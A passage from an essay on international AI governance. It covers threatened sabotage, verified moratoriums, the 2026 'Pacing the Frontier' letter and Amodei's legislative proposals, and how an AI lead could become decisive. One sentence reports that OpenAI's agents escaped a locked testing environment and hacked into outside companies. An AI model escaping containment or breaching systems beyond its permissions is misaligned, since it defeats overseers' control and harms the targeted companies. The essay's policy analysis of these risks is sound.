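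Timing makes the threat harder to believe. Rendall and colleagues say it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless activity. They cite a 2025 working paper by RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risk of preventive attack on AI projects. Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see concrete evidence of it. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially once the rival's AI was visibly improving itself. If they are right, the threat is least believable early on, when sabotage would work best, and it may already be too late by the time the threat is most believable.

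Past decisions about nuclear programmes give some idea of what governments would do. American officials considered attacking China's bomb project in 1963 and 1964 but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in October 1964. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret weapons programme. Neither China nor Iraq had nuclear weapons when these decisions were made, so attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be a much bigger step than either government took. Taiwan, with its chip factories, might be a more tempting place to interfere. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

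Threatening sabotage as the penalty for breaking an agreement could still be useful. The agreement would define the line between self-protection and supremacy, and its inspectors could see who crossed it.

### A verified moratorium

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the institute, report polling in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also quote the American Enterprise Institute's objection that stopping alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". Their model suggests that pausing can serve each state's interest when both fear catastrophe enough, but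 each would still have to find out whether the other had paused.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of advanced chips, which come from a few factories, and as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and visit the data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work forever, because better algorithms will let developers do more with ordinary hardware. As a made-up example, suppose the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls by two-thirds each year. A project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in four years. A moratorium enforced only by counting chips would therefore work for a limited time. A longer one would also have to restrict research, which would be much harder for inspectors to monitor.

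Inspections only need to make cheating slow enough for others to respond. If a cheater would need eighteen months to build a superintelligence and inspectors would notice within six, everyone else would have a year to respond. A defensive realist could accept that. An offensive realist would point out that governments have often been wrong about what inspectors would find, and that one mistake here could be permanent. Hostile powers have accepted intrusive checks before. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union watched each other destroy more than 2,600 missiles. The United States left the treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating, but the missiles from the 1980s were gone.

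A moratorium also freezes the ranking of countries when it begins. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. India has always refused to sign it because it treats countries unequally. China would have a similar complaint about any AI treaty that stopped it from catching up but let the United States keep the most powerful existing systems. A fair moratorium would probably have to cover the use of existing systems as well as the building of new ones.

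The Baruch Plan of 1946 shows how a deal can fail over the order of its steps. The United States offered to hand over its atomic bombs to international control, but only once the international system was working, and with no Soviet veto over punishments. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side was asking the other to be defenceless for a while, and they never reached an agreement. Rendall and colleagues think proposals for an international AI monopoly face some of the same obstacles, and that joint research on safety might succeed even if these larger proposals fail.

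### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking governments to help them slow down. More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that the industry might have to pace development so that society could prepare.

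In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they don't call for an immediate one. They write that companies and countries are both under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes the text. The request is mild, but a security-seeking state needs this kind of mutual alternative before it can safely hold back.

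In September, Amodei proposed talks with authoritarian governments, outside evaluators inside every leading company, and common limits among companies in democracies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) went further and outlined American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block dangerous training, and impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. He still thinks that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep the chip controls, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz 2026) lists three bills that Amodei backs for restraining China.

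The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that a waiting period would cause a median delay of about two months for AI that can do all AI research, and of three and a half to five months for AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both figures are very uncertain. In June, David Sacks, a critic of regulation and formerly President Trump's "AI czar", put the American lead over China at six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). If both estimates are right, the United States would still be four to seven months ahead at the first milestone and one to five and a half months ahead at the second, even if China didn't slow down at all.

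Sacks's main objection in November, however, was "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies want rules that they can afford and smaller competitors can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September, he had argued that the companies were free to slow down by themselves, and that product liability, not an approval system, should discipline them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

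Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies, and legislators could address this by exempting everyone who isn't training the most capable models. Liability is a weaker alternative because it applies after the harm, and no court could collect damages from a company whose AI had taken over. It also can't do much about a foreign government. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. Asking each company to slow down on its own doesn't address the problem in the employees' letter, which is that each company expects the others to continue.

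In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, which applies the question about checks to companies. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. VandeHei and Allen report that the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were no new laws.

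Critics on the other side think the proposals are far too small. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving AI. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure. Lifland estimates that waiting 14 days each time would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks.

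Lifland would reverse Amodei's order by having the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. In terms of Kydd's reassurance game, a two-week wait gives Beijing almost no information, because an expansionist state would give up so little by waiting that it might do the same to lull its rival. A full pause would be a much stronger signal, but one much longer than the American lead would risk everything on China's response. A useful pause would fall somewhere between the two, and a state that is ahead can risk a larger gesture than one that is level with its rival.

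Beijing might also see a slowdown that keeps the chip controls as a way for the leading country to pause without giving up its lead. VandeHei and Allen describe a November memo in which OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman argue for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold. If China's companies accepted the same thresholds and inspections, neither side would have to trust the other's motives.

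### A lead that becomes decisive by itself

Each measure discussed so far involves a decision that somebody can judge. The hardest case is when a state keeps a lead for defence and the lead becomes decisive without anyone choosing that outcome.

A lead in AI meant for self-protection could become supremacy even if it doesn't get any longer. When the length of tasks that AI can complete was doubling every seven months, a nine-month lead meant that the leader's systems could handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the follower's could. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lead means tasks about 5.7 times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month, the ratio would be more than 500. Task length doesn't measure military power, and the follower might catch up through theft or distillation, but the gap in capability can grow enormously without either state changing what it does.

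AI already helps speed up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Every step in this process can look like ordinary business. For example, a company releases a better model because a competitor is about to, and the government allows it because the lead is modest.

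The four schools disagree about this case more sharply than about any rung of the ladder. An offensive realist would call it good luck and advise the government to use it. A defensive realist would worry about the months before the lead became decisive, when a rival that saw it coming would have its strongest reason to attack. Just-war theorists judge acts, and they would find no act of aggression to condemn here. For republicans, it makes no difference that no one decided on this outcome, because the other states are at the leader's mercy either way.

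The republicans seem right about the situation, but the just-war theorists' focus on acts still helps to show when blame would begin. A government that drifted into a decisive lead has done nothing wrong until it knows, or could easily have found out, what it has. After that, keeping the lead is a choice, though giving it up safely is hard. Publishing the most dangerous systems would arm terrorists as well as rivals, and waiting for a rival to catch up might hand the same power to an expansionist state. Sharing defensive results, such as software fixes and stronger encryption, would give others back some of their protection at less risk. Joint control of the systems would restore more, but governments could hardly build a trustworthy joint authority in the few months they might have.

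A state that wants only safety has to prepare while its lead is still modest. It could agree with its rivals on how to measure the gap and on what it would do if the gap passed a certain size, such as stopping training until inspectors from both sides had examined its AI systems. The rivals would also have to be able to see the measurements. If evaluators inside the leading company reported only to their own government, no one else would know whether its lead had become decisive.
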